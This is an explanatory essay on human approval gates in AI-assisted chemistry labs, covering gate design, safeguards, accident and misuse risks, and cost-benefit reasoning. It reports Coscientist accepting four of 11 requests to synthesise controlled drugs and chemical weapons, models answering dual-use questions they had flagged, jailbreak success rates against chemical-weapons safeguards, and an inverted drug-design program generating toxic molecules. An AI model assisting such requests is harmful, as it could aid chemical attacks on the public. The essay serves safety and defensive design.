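# Human approval gates in AI-assisted chemistry workflows

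## What is an approval gate, and what happens in an AI-run chemistry workflow?

An approval gate is a point where a workflow stops until an authorised person approves the next step. Laboratories had such gates long before artificial intelligence. For example, a supervisor signs a risk assessment before a student starts a reaction, and a site manager signs a permit before a contractor opens a pipe. An agent, which is a language model that plans and acts by calling software tools or instruments, can now design a set of experiments, write the instructions for a laboratory robot and choose the next experiment based on the results of the last one. A gate requires a person to approve one of these decisions before the workflow uses equipment or chemicals to carry it out.

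Machines chose chemistry experiments before language-model agents did. Koscher, Canty and colleagues (2023) built a platform that made 294 previously unreported dye-like molecules over three automatic rounds of design, synthesis and measurement. One program proposes synthesis routes, and automated instruments purify and identify the products, according to Jensen Lab's *Toward autonomous molecular discovery*. Language models broadened what such systems could do. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026), in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, distinguish three kinds of system by function. A reaction-prediction model takes in a molecule and returns an answer. An agent runs in a loop, where it can look things up, run code, call chemistry software and revise its plan. An autonomous experimental system connects such decisions to physical equipment, and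 the language model may be only one component, alongside optimisers, robot controllers, sensors and safety devices.

A laboratory where software chooses experiments and machines carry out much of the work is usually called a self-driving laboratory, though people still do a good deal.

### A dye screen, from design to analysis

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, asked an agent in Toronto which conditions produce the most of a dye that chemists already know how to make. The work follows the design-make-test-analyse cycle, which consists of choosing the experiments, making the samples, measuring them, and interpreting the measurements before choosing again.

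In the design step, a chemist gives the agent a goal, a list of available materials and a budget. The agent searches the literature and drafts a plate layout, with a different set of conditions in each small well and a few control wells for comparison. Each request the agent makes to a program, database or instrument, such as a search or calculation, is called a tool call. Chemists read the draft and correct it.

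A layout must still be translated into steps a robot can execute. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, a scientist and an engineer could spend weeks turning an experimental goal into steps for one automated platform. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) describes AutoLabs, an agent that does this translation. Its developers tested it on five increasingly complex tasks, the harder ones involving heating, cooling, stirring and transfers between vials, and it translated all five. The test was small, and the developers chose the tasks themselves. The result still matters for approval gates because the scientist and engineer also examined the plan closely during their weeks of back-and-forth.

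Automation is patchiest in the make step. A robot can dispense, heat, stir and filter, but someone has to prepare the stock solutions and load the deck. In the Toronto screen, people did all the pipetting and filtering by hand. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, lists obstacles including sticky powders, viscous liquids and sensitive intermediates. Coley calls today's best autonomous laboratories "fenced-in explorers" that move quickly inside a search space people have defined.

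Next, in the test step, the agent requests a measurement of a particular well, and the instrument's control software runs it. In the analyse step, the agent reads the data, distinguishes poor conditions from botched samples, ranks the conditions and decides what to measure or make next. This takes judgement because starting material that has vanished from a well may have turned into the dye or into something else. An agent that looked only at how much starting material was left could rank the conditions wrongly, so chemists check its reading of the spectra. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an error at this stage can pass from a written decision into a calculation, and from there into a physical experiment.

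### Campaigns, and how much of them anyone watches

A campaign is several turns of the cycle towards one goal, under one set of limits. A person may have little to do once a campaign is running, as an experiment with grocery-store food colouring shows. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that mixed red, yellow and blue dye with water until the mixture absorbed light like a target sample. No reaction takes place, so the task carries almost no risk. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made the decisions in three of the six campaigns, using only a tool to run Python code and a tool to propose the next mixture. A conventional optimisation program made them in the other three. People prepared the dyes, fixed the total volume and supplied the target. The robot then pipetted, a plate reader measured, and each campaign went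 through 48 mixtures in about four hours without anyone stepping in.

A gate at every step is unappealing because the reviews can take as long as the experiments. The agent took about 19 seconds to propose a mixture, and the machines took about four and a half minutes to make and measure it. If a reviewer had spent five minutes approving each of the 48 proposals, the reviews would have added four hours, doubling the length of the campaign and keeping a chemist at the screen throughout.

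Sometimes the agent doesn't decide each step either. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a system where an agent sets up an optimisation campaign, then hands the repetitive loop to ordinary software, which returns control only when the progress needs interpreting or the plan needs to change. One such campaign, in a continuous-flow reactor, ran for five days and raised the yield from 30% to 59% over 23 experiments.

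Li and colleagues classify agents by the largest loop they can close without mandatory human intervention. At the lowest of their four levels, a person or a fixed procedure completes each consequential step, and at the highest, agents set the scientific agenda themselves. Operators who add an approval gate therefore deliberately lower an agent's level. Even a very capable model is at the lowest level if a chemist must approve every consequential step, though its operators may be content with that.

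The person who approves an experiment need not be in the laboratory. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers. Arias and Taylor stress in *Scientific Discovery at the Press of a Button* that researchers both program and conduct their experiments remotely. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has announced $380 million for 20 teams to build a national network of these laboratories, whose subjects include chemistry, and a private funder, the Astera Institute, is adding about $20 million. NSF's call for proposals, *Test Bed*, specifies facilities that run custom workflows programmed by their users. An approval gate in such a facility has to combine the customer's knowledge of the experiment's purpose with the operator's knowledge of the equipment.

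### The parts of a gate

The step proposed at an approval gate must be specific enough that what runs afterwards is what the reviewer approved. "Screen conditions for the dye", for example, is too vague. In Liu and colleagues' system, the agent drafts limits for the whole campaign, and the researcher sees them on a card that lists the wells, the objective, the measurement method and the number of injections into the instrument. The software then checks every later request against the approved limits, which the agent cannot reword. One approval can therefore cover a long run of measurements.

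The trigger is the condition that makes the gate stop a step. It can be as simple as "every new campaign". It can also depend on what the step involves, such as an unfamiliar substance or a temperature above some limit, and then the gate is only as reliable as the software's ability to detect that condition.

A reviewer's decision also depends on the evidence they see. The approval card works well for deciding whether an instrument should spend a day on a plate of dye. Liu and colleagues state that their checks are operational and that none assesses whether an experiment is hazardous. A reviewer facing an unfamiliar reaction would also want to know what else it might form, how much heat it gives off, and where the agent got its procedure. For riskier hardware actions, *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern in which the agent drafts the protocol, explains what it intends,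 and waits for approval before any instrument moves, heats a reactor or uses up a sample. The explanation helps, but it comes from the same agent that wrote the plan.

A reviewer can approve a plan, ask for more, or reject it. The Toronto card has only two buttons, approve and deny, but a denied plan returns to a draft that the agent can revise, so denial also serves as a request for changes. If an interface has no way to request changes, a reviewer with a small doubt must either reject the plan outright or approve it despite the doubt.

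The record should include the version of the plan the reviewer saw, the evidence they were shown, their decision, and their name. Without that version of the plan, nobody can later tell whether the reviewer was careless or the plan changed after a sound approval.

Last, the designers must decide what the workflow does while it waits for an answer, and what it does if none comes. Waiting is easy if the plan has not started, because the plan stays a draft and nothing enters the instrument's queue. A workflow that goes ahead after, say, an hour without an answer is called fail-open, and one that keeps waiting is called fail-closed.

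### Gates and other safeguards

Several other safeguards can also stop an experiment, and people often run the names together. They differ in who or what decides, and when.

| Safeguard | Who or what decides | When it acts | In the dye screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | An authorised person | Before the step | A chemist approves the plate before the queue opens |
| Model refusal | The language model | On receiving a request | The model declines to design the screen |
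| Deterministic check | A fixed software rule | Before a command reaches a machine | The software rejects a volume outside the permitted range |
| Interlock | A device or program guarding the machine | At the moment of an unsafe control action | The heater will not start while the stirrer is off |
| Emergency stop | A person who sees trouble | During the work | An operator halts the run |
| Review after the fact | A person reading the records | After the work | A chemist re-examines the spectra |

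Whether a model refuses a dangerous experiment depends on the information it has. Qin and colleagues deliberately did not tell their agent that it was mixing colours, and the prompt mentioned only inputs *x* and outputs *y*. This was a fair way to test general problem-solving with food colouring, but an agent given the same kind of prompt for reactive chemicals could not have recognised a dangerous mixture and refused it.

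Deterministic checks always give the same answer to the same input, without relying on a language model's judgement. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes one for laboratory instruments. The user and the agent agree on the allowed range of every setting at the start of a campaign. The software then rejects any proposal that goes outside a range or omits a setting, rather than filling the gap with a default. The paper uses the term "deterministic gate" for this check, although no person approves anything at that point. Ren and colleagues' software similarly tests each command for a known name, the required inputs, valid types and permitted values. Such checks immediately catch a misplaced decimal point that puts a value out of range, but they also pass any plan whose numbers are all in range, however foolish the chemistry.

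Interlocks come from process engineering. In *Control systems*, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, distinguishes them from trips and alarms. An interlock prevents control actions that might start a hazard, whether an operator or the control system attempts them. A trip detects that a process has left its safe limits and acts to bring it back. An alarm only alerts a person, who must then respond correctly. According to HSE, engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system fails to do so one time in ten, or one time in a hundred at best with exceptional care. These figures describe operators responding to events on a plant, often in a hurry, so they do not apply directly to a chemist reading a plan at a desk, but they do explain why engineers would not accept a signature in place of an interlock.

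The emergency stop in Toronto halts the agent by refusing new submissions and pausing the program that wakes it when results arrive. It doesn't stop reactions already under way in a vessel, so the name "emergency stop" can be misleading.

### Why a reaction is not a program

Software is easier to interrupt or undo than a chemical reaction. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file, and in the physics system described above, either of the two main programs can crash and restart mid-campaign without losing information. A reaction uses up its starting materials, and no command can restore them or recover a vapour that has left the vessel. The mixture also keeps changing while a reviewer reads. Even in the harmless dye screen, an unplanned hour of waiting gives the wells an extra hour to react, which makes the comparison between conditions less reliable.

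At larger scale, the danger is heat. According to HSE's guidance on reaction hazards, thermal runaway begins when a reaction generates heat faster than its surroundings carry it away. A warmer mixture usually reacts faster and heats itself further, and the rising pressure can burst the vessel. When engineers work out the worst case for a batch reactor, the failures they consider include loss of cooling and loss of stirring, both of which a naive "pause everything" command would cause.

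Interrupting a chemical process can be dangerous, as an accident near Seveso, in northern Italy, shows. On 10 July 1976 a safety disc burst on a reactor at the Icmesa chemical company, and a cloud containing a highly toxic dioxin escaped for about twenty minutes. According to HSE's *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*, the plant had interrupted the production cycle without stirring or cooling the reaction mass, which then stood for longer. The interruption was one of several failings: the final batch had departed from operating procedures, the reactor had no automatic control system, and the plant had no equipment to catch what the vent released. An industrial reactor also stores far more heat than a plate of tiny wells, so the accident is weak evidence about the risk of pausing a dye screen.

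HSE notes that some safe states are passive, such as cutting the power, while others need continued action, such as emergency cooling. A gate in the middle of a synthesis therefore needs a holding state that chemists have worked out beforehand, with a list of which pumps, stirrers and coolers keep running while the reaction waits for approval. The gate also needs a deadline. Laboratory tests can estimate how long a runaway reaction takes to go from its onset to its fastest rate of heating. If that is twenty minutes and the reviewer usually answers within the hour, an automatic trip has to provide the protection.

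## What harms are approval gates meant to prevent?

A reviewer at an approval gate may be guarding against a customer who wants to poison someone, a reaction that overheats, or a mix-up that leads to months of work on the wrong molecule. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, an essay by a chemist who works on testing AI models, uses "security" for preventing deliberate misuse and "safety" for preventing unintended harm. The third problem, an agent's error that later steps build on, fits neither term well because it may ruin a project without hurting anyone.

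Each of these harms needs a different gate. Having chemists reread their own plans may catch a wrong temperature, but it won't stop a chemist with bad intentions. A safety officer who checks how much heat a reaction gives off has no particular reason to notice that the product is the wrong molecule, since that molecule may be safe to make.

### Deliberate misuse

In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, asked an American drug-discovery company to speak at a conference about how people might misuse its software. The company's program invented molecules and scored them. Normally the score rose with the predicted effect on a disease target and fell with predicted toxicity. Fabio Urbina and three co-authors reported in 2022 that they had reversed the penalty, so that predicted toxicity raised the score too. *Dual Use of Artificial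 Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by Ekins, one of the four, reports that the program produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold in under six hours on the company's server. The molecules included known chemical warfare agents and new structures with higher predicted toxicity.

Nobody made or tested any of these molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, therefore says the experiment showed how easily people can redirect such a program but left open whether the new structures are as toxic as predicted. The result is still serious, and *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* calls it a wake-up call.

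The whole experiment ran on a computer, so no gate in a laboratory could have stopped it. People reviewed the work only when it was time to publish. Spiez Laboratory approved the paper before the four submitted it, and the journal's editor and reviewers then removed details the authors had left in. Ekins now recommends weighing benefits against risks before such a project starts, and asking whether anyone should do it at all. "Keep a human in the loop" is one of ten recommendations in the slides.

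A year later, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested an agent that could also run equipment. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) describes the agent, later known as Coscientist. It used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to search the web, do calculations, read instrument manuals and write code for a liquid-handling robot, and it had successfully planned and run two standard reactions. To test for misuse, the researchers asked it to make a set of substances drawn from the two strictest schedules of US drug law and a list of known chemical weapons.

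The agent accepted four of the 11 requests, proposing a synthesis for each and trying to look up how to carry it out. It refused two immediately because it recognised the names of a notorious drug and a notorious chemical weapon. It refused the other five only after finding more information about the substances through a web search. The researchers carried out none of the syntheses, so nobody knows whether the four proposals would have worked.

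Eleven requests are too few to give a reliable rate. Even if they had been a random sample of dangerous requests, the true acceptance rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 15% and 65%. The models are also several generations old. The five late refusals are more informative than the percentage, because they show that whether the agent refused depended on what its search returned. Boiko and colleagues expected the agent to recognise misuse mainly for compounds that are already well known. A gate that lets requests through unless the agent flags them has the same weakness.

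Most requests that could have a harmful use are much less obvious than a request for a notorious poison. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a more recent test that Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, built with input from a centre at the US standards agency NIST. Chemists wrote 600 questions that a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm might equally ask, covering molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and information handling. Scale tested more than 30 models on them and also measured how much a model helped people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry.

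| Who answered the DualChem questions | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Chemistry graduates without a model's help | 32% |
| Chemistry graduates with a model's help | 48% |
| Average model on its own | 50% |
| Best models on their own | 67% |

Help from a model raised the graduates' score by half, to about the level of an average model working alone. The graduates may therefore have added little to what the model told them, although the comparison is only fair if people and models faced similar questions. The scores measure written answers, and someone who can correctly explain how to purify a product may still fail to purify it.

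DualChem also found that models often flagged a question as potentially dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, and then answered it anyway. An approval gate could escalate these questions to a person. However, the models and experts agreed only weakly when they rated how serious a question was, so a gate that relied on the models' ratings would send reviewers many harmless requests and let some serious ones through.

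The name of a compound is rarely enough to show whether a request is dangerous. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026), a paper on screening chemical requests, argues that a test of dual-use safety must establish what practical help a model gives with a specific compound and a specific activity. A human reviewer must establish the same thing. A request to identify a toxic substance in a water sample is very different from a request to make a kilogram of it. The requester matters too, since a hospital laboratory may have a good reason for a request that would be alarming from a new customer with no affiliation.

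A gate against misuse therefore needs a reviewer who is independent of the person asking, and who knows who that person is, what they want the product for and where it will go. The software also has to enforce the reviewer's decision. Kumar and colleagues recommend separating capability from permission, so that a language model can propose experiments but does not have unrestricted power to run them. Their recommended controls include identity checks, limits on which chemicals the system can take from the store, and authorisation in stages. They warn against relying on one generative model to approve another. Boiko and colleagues considered fully monitored cloud laboratories safer than machines that anyone with a connection can operate, because the large operators already screen and monitor experiments.

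### How much does AI add to the chemical weapons risk?

DualChem's scores suggest that AI can supply some of the knowledge an attacker would need. People disagree about how much a lack of knowledge was holding attackers back.

In *The Sarin shortcut*, an opinion piece in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Jogalekar (2025) argues that AI lowers the barrier to making nerve agents. Software for designing molecules and planning syntheses used to require a licence, an institution and some programming, but language models increasingly let people use similar tools in ordinary language. Jogalekar concludes that AI makes the production and use of nerve agents "marginally but consequentially more probable". Jogalekar concedes that this may not lead to a spread of basement laboratories and mass casualties, and bases the argument on the political damage that even a few more successful attacks could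 do.

There is similar evidence from biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models outperformed novices who had only the internet, and sometimes outperformed experts. The tasks were all on a computer, though, and none was about chemistry. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, leading AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major chemical attack carried out with AI's help as a credible concern. Their concern is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't show how likely such an attack is.

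The opposing argument is that an attacker's real difficulties are physical. Jogalekar's own evidence supports this, since there was no publicly documented case of an amateur trying to make a nerve agent in the previous two decades. Jogalekar attributes this to tight control of the starting materials rather than a lack of chemical know-how, but thinks AI could weaken that barrier too. In *A different shade of grey*, a reply to Urbina and colleagues, von Csefalvay (2022) dismisses the prospect of AI inventing new chemical weapons as an "unreasonable spectre" and remarks that the world already has enough of them. This is a good objection to treating 40,000 new structures as 40,000 new threats, since an attacker could use an existing poison. It is a weaker objection to concerns about AI that helps someone make or handle a known substance.

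Hands-on skill is another obstacle. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* gives everyday examples, such as adapting to a cracked piece of glassware, or sensing from experience that a spot on a test plate is in the wrong place. Chemists struggle to write this knowledge down, so a model trained on text can pass on little of it. Chemicals also can't multiply after release as pathogens can, so the harm they do is limited by the amount somebody has made and released, although some are dangerous in very small doses.

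The answer also depends on who the attacker is. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* distinguishes people by their resources:

- Low-resource actors are ordinary people with no real understanding of synthesis and access only to consumer shops. A model can explain things to them, but they would still lack materials, equipment and practice.
- Moderate-resource actors are committed, reasonably knowledgeable individuals or small groups with some laboratory equipment or computing power. The paper's example is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that made sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995.
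- High-resource actors are states or organisations like them, which can recruit experts and spend years on development. They may be able to rebuild restricted data and models for themselves.

AI probably adds most for the middle group. They may already have a workplace and some training, so advice on a failed experiment could help them a great deal, while a state can hire an adviser. Aum Shinrikyo also shows that a determined group could overcome the physical obstacles without AI. These findings suggest that AI adds some risk from people who already have part of what they need, but there is too little evidence to estimate how much. None of these studies measured whether AI helps anyone make a substance in the lab, which researchers could test safely only with harmless substitutes.

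Automated laboratories could change this balance. If most would-be attackers lack laboratory skill, a machine that weighs, mixes, heats and purifies on request could make up for it. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* raises the same possibility, contrasting the difficulty of using a laboratory well with the move towards self-driving ones. People still do much of the handling, so a malicious customer would usually have to get past staff who see the materials. As operators automate that work, fewer people will be there to notice something odd, and a deliberate approval step will have to replace that informal check.

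### Misuse outside the laboratory

A laboratory's approval gate controls only the equipment behind it. It cannot stop someone who asks a chatbot for advice and then works by hand in a garage or takes the advice to a laboratory with laxer rules. It also cannot control a design program on a private computer, as the experiment by Urbina and colleagues showed. After an approved experiment, a thief could still take the product from the store, so locks and stock records are needed to prevent that.

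Other safeguards have to cover these cases. Developers can train their models to refuse and can monitor conversations, suppliers can check who is buying, and governments can restrict materials, as they do for chemicals scheduled under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Refusals are getting harder to defeat but still fail sometimes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives a single attempt a 1.4% chance of breaking through the chemical-weapons safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

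A good approval gate therefore makes a laboratory harder to misuse, but it does little to reduce the threat of chemical weapons in general. It gives the laboratory much more control over accidents, because the dangerous step happens on its own equipment.

### Accidents

An unsafe plan can look reasonable on paper. For example, a chemist may have run a reaction many times in a small flask when an agent proposes the same recipe in a vessel of the same shape but ten times as wide. Volume grows with the cube of the width, so the new vessel holds 1,000 times as much mixture, which produces 1,000 times as much heat. Surface area grows only with the square, so there is 100 times as much wall for the heat to escape through, and each litre of mixture has a tenth of the cooling surface. The larger batch may therefore heat itself faster than it can cool, even though the concentrations, temperature setting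 and order of steps are unchanged.

Written procedures also leave things out. Chemists write them for other chemists, who already know to add a reactive ingredient slowly or leave a vessel vented, but a robot does only what its instructions specify. Steps that are safe individually can be dangerous together, for instance when two experiments send incompatible waste to the same bottle. A sound plan can also be dangerous if the laboratory doesn't match it, such as when somebody has put the wrong bottle in the rack.

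Chemical risk depends on many factors. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* lists the molecule, starting materials, reaction, conditions, scale and route of exposure, among others, and notes that changing just one can transform the risk. Similarity to a known procedure therefore doesn't guarantee safety. The essay adds that an unpredictable process is itself a safety concern, because it is harder to foresee what will happen when something goes wrong. A reviewer could reasonably approve fifty repeats of a well-understood reaction at once, but ask to see the first result of an erratic one before allowing a second run.

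Agents can correct some of their own mistakes. When Boiko and colleagues' agent wrote its protocol for the two standard reactions, it used the wrong name for the device that heats and shakes the plate. It noticed the error, looked up the documentation and fixed the code, and the protocol ran. This mistake was easy to find because the software has no device of that name. But if the agent had chosen a temperature within the heater's range that was wrong for the reaction, the protocol would have run without an error.

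It is doubtful that a model would spot the danger by itself. Models that score highly on general multiple-choice questions tend to do markedly worse at recognising laboratory hazards. General chatbot safety scores are also a poor guide to whether a model will notice that a vessel is too full. A fluent explanation can easily persuade a researcher that the model understands more than it does, and Kumar and colleagues point to the overconfident misinformation that models give non-experts. They argue that developers need safety tests specific to chemistry, and cite as an example ChemSafetyBench, a 2024 collection of more than 30,000 test items on chemical properties, legal uses and synthesis.

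A gate against accidents needs a reviewer who understands the reaction and the equipment and can see the quantities, the vessel, the expected heat and the arrangements for cooling and waste. The person who proposed the experiment can help with the review, since they want to avoid an accident as much as anyone. A second person is still worthwhile because people easily overlook their own assumptions.

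A reviewer approving a plan cannot foresee a specific machine fault, such as a stirrer jamming overnight. Interlocks and automatic trips have to deal with the fault when it happens. But the reviewer can ask beforehand what the reaction will do if the stirrer stops, and refuse to approve the plan until it includes an answer.

### Errors that later steps build on

An agent's mistake can also do harm by going unnoticed. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, September 2026) describes a chemistry agent that began with an ordinary question about whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver and bile ducts. The agent made a small mistake and kept going. Mukherjee worries that when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision, it can affect which tools the agent calls, what evidence it uses and what it decides afterwards.

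One case cannot show how common the problem is, but small error rates add up over a long workflow, which suggests that the problem matters. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an agent passes on its results 20 times in a project and gets each handover right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and nothing catches them, the chance that all 20 handovers are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about one project in three would contain at least one error. If a check caught nine out of ten errors as they occurred, only about one project in 25 would contain an uncaught error. This is why a modest check at each handover can do more good than a careful review at the end.

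The errors can be as basic as running a tool on the wrong molecule. *DrugCoding* (2026) compares an agent for drug discovery with three general agents, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Moonshot's Kimi, on tasks that require calls to chemistry software. In cases where the agents chose the right tools in the right order, Codex gave a tool the wrong molecule or pair of molecules in 494 actions, Claude Code in 398, Kimi in 463 and DrugCoding in 111. Choosing the wrong tool accounted for only 60 to 63 failed tasks for each general agent, and 14 for DrugCoding.

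Passing on the wrong molecule is a serious error because it is easy to miss. The calculation still finishes normally and returns a believable number. The general agents also had hundreds of failures where the program crashed or could not read its input, but people can at least see that a crash has happened. In a second comparison, with two other systems (Claude Science and Rosalind Workbench), there were no crashes or unreadable inputs. The eight to 15 failures for each system came from choosing the wrong tool or giving it the wrong input. Better agents may therefore make fewer mistakes, but ones that are harder for reviewers to see.

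Li and colleagues list other errors that can go unnoticed in a chemistry workflow. Converting a molecule between file formats can lose its stereochemistry, the arrangement of its atoms in space. Two arrangements of the same atoms can have very different effects in the body. Units can get mixed up, and two databases can disagree about which substance a name refers to. Li and colleagues recommend that an agent detect and explain such failures, then retry, switch tools or ask a person for help.

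Software can catch many of these errors without a person's help. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes an agent for biological research that checks whether each drug's identifier matches the intended drug. Without the check, a third of 30 test cases would have gone forward with the wrong molecule or an uncertain spatial arrangement. The agent also found 13 chemistry errors and repaired all of them by searching a public database for the drug's name. The test was small, and a name search will presumably work less well for a new compound that is in no database. Still, a reviewer comparing long strings of letters by eye would be slower and probably less accurate, so it makes sense to leave this comparison to software and call a person when it finds a conflict it cannot resolve.

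People are more useful for catching errors of judgement. *Mozi* (2026), which describes a drug-discovery agent, gives the example of choosing the wrong variant of a protein at the start of a project. Every later calculation can be correct but useless, because the protein has nothing to do with the disease. The agent therefore works in stages, and the results of each must pass a quality gate before the next begins. A biologist could review the choice of protein in a few minutes at the end of the first stage. If nobody checks it until chemists have made a hundred compounds, the mistake will have wasted months of work and all the material.

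An error can also outlast the project. Some agents store their conclusions and retrieve them for later tasks, so a wrong molecule saved to memory can turn up in unrelated work. For this reason, *PRAXIS* applies its identifier check before anything enters the memory. A person who approves only physical experiments would never see results being saved.

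## Which steps should wait for a person?

Decisions before and after the physical experiment can have gates too. A chemistry workflow has seven plausible places for a gate, which differ in what a reviewer can see, what the laboratory can still undo and what is lost by waiting.

| Place for a gate | What the reviewer can see | What the laboratory can still undo | What delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
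| Choice of target | The molecule, the customer and the purpose, but no procedure | Everything | Very little, since no work has started |
| Synthesis plan | The route, quantities, expected heat and by-products, all on paper | Everything except the time spent planning | Hours or days of a chemist's attention, but no idle equipment |
| Purchase of materials | The exact substances, amounts and supplier | An order that has not shipped; after that, someone must store or dispose of the goods | Extra time on top of delivery |
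| Machine instructions | Every volume, temperature, wait and position | Everything, since no machine has moved | Slow reading, because the list may be very long |
| Start of the run | The actual bottles and vessels on the machine | Most of it, though opened or mixed solutions may not keep | Idle instruments and ageing solutions |
| Change of scale | Measurements from the small run | The larger batch, which does not exist yet | Perhaps days of extra heat measurements |
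| Release of product or results | The product, its analysis and the raw data | The release, but not the materials used or any accident on the way | A waiting customer, or a next experiment without data |

The reviewer has little to judge by early in the workflow, when the laboratory can still undo everything, and sees much more only after the laboratory has spent money, opened bottles or made the product.

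Misuse is easiest to stop when the target compound is being chosen. A reviewer who knows the customer and the purpose can often decide within minutes whether the work is legitimate. Someone who first sees the work as a list of pipetting steps may be unable to tell what the product is or what it is for. However, a chemist can't judge whether the reaction will overheat until there is a synthesis plan.

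Purchasing is easy to overlook as a gate because most laboratories already have staff who place orders. If an agent can't order materials itself, it can use only what people have chosen to stock. This restriction is weak in a large cloud laboratory that stocks a wide range of substances for its other customers.

The review of machine instructions should be separate from the approval to start because the two catch different mistakes. Reviewing the instructions won't reveal that the wrong bottle is in the rack, so whoever approves the start has to look at the machine itself, or at least at photographs and scanned labels. A change of scale also needs its own approval because the first approval was based on how a smaller vessel cools.

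A person should approve results as well as products. The A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, a correction followed after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. A gate before the experiments would not have helped, because the doubtful step was the interpretation. A specialist reading the raw data before publication might have raised the same questions.

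### When a gate is worth its cost

A simple rule helps to choose among these places. A gate pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the step is harmful, d is the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful step, L is the size of the loss if nobody stops it, and c is the cost of the review and the delay. The left side is the loss that one review prevents on average.

In an invented case, an agent wants to repeat a reaction in a larger vessel. One such request in 1,000 would cause an accident costing $500,000, a reviewer stops 60% of the dangerous requests, and each review costs $80. The expected saving per review, p × d × L, is 0.001 × 0.6 × $500,000, or $300. This is more than the $80 cost, so the gate is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile when fewer than one request in 3,750 is dangerous.

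For a routine measurement checked by the same reviewer, the chance of harm is 0.00001 and the worst likely outcome is $5,000 of damage to the instrument. The review prevents an average loss of three cents, which pays for little more than a second of the reviewer's time at $80 an hour.

The value of p should be the chance of harm that remains after the other safeguards have acted. If a deterministic check catches nine in ten of the dangerous requests in the first case, p falls to 0.0001 and the review prevents only $30 of loss, which is less than it costs. The value of d may fall too, because the dangerous requests that get past the software may also be hard for a person to spot.

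The same reasoning limits how many gates are worth having in a row. A second, equally good reviewer can stop only what the first one missed. If their mistakes are independent, the second review prevents another $120 of loss, which is still more than it costs, but a third prevents only $48, which is less than it costs. Two chemists with the same training will tend to miss the same things, so the second review probably prevents less than $120. A second reviewer with different knowledge, such as a process safety engineer, is likely to add more.

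The cost c includes the reviewer's time, idle machines, spoiled samples and the value of sound experiments that the reviewer stops. The rule assumes that a reviewer can only stop a step or let it pass. A reviewer who edits the plan can make it worse, as some users did in a PNNL test described below.

### Why rare catastrophes need a different rule

The calculation works for accidents and errors because a laboratory can count how often they happen. It doesn't work for the rare request from someone who wants to cause mass harm. Suppose that such an attack would do $10 billion of damage and that d and c are as before. The gate would then be worth having if more than one request in 75 million were malicious. No laboratory could show that its own rate was lower than that. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high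 as 3/n. A laboratory that had handled 100,000 requests, all harmless, could therefore rule out only rates above about one in 33,000. It would need about 225 million harmless requests to show that the gate was not worth having.

The calculation has two other problems. First, someone who intends harm looks for the place with the least scrutiny, so p depends on whether the gate exists. Removing a gate because nobody has tried anything may prompt someone to try. Second, the laboratory bears c while people outside it suffer most of L, so a laboratory that considers only its own share will install too few gates.

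A mandatory gate, which applies to every request in a defined class regardless of anyone's estimate of p, is easier to defend here. The class should be narrow, because the same argument could otherwise justify a gate on everything: almost any chance of catastrophe outweighs $80 if the catastrophe is large enough. Reviewing 20 requests a year that involve chemicals scheduled under the Chemical Weapons Convention would cost $1,600 at $80 each. Reviewing 36,000 ordinary reactions at the same price would cost $2.9 million, and the few that mattered would be hard to notice among the rest.

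### Approving every action

Designers also have to decide how much one approval covers. At the narrowest, it covers a single action. AutoDNA, an automated molecular biology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, stored a message in DNA and read it back. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), a news report from *China Science Daily*, gives the number of hardware operations in that cycle as 11,382. At 30 seconds each, approving them all would take a person about 95 hours. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the run, in which the machines performed 9,365 operations in 162.9 hours, or about one a minute, day and night, for almost a week.

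At that rate, reviewers would find it hard to avoid approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as requests accumulate. They would also learn little from each request, because a command to move a tube looks the same in a safe experiment as in a dangerous one.

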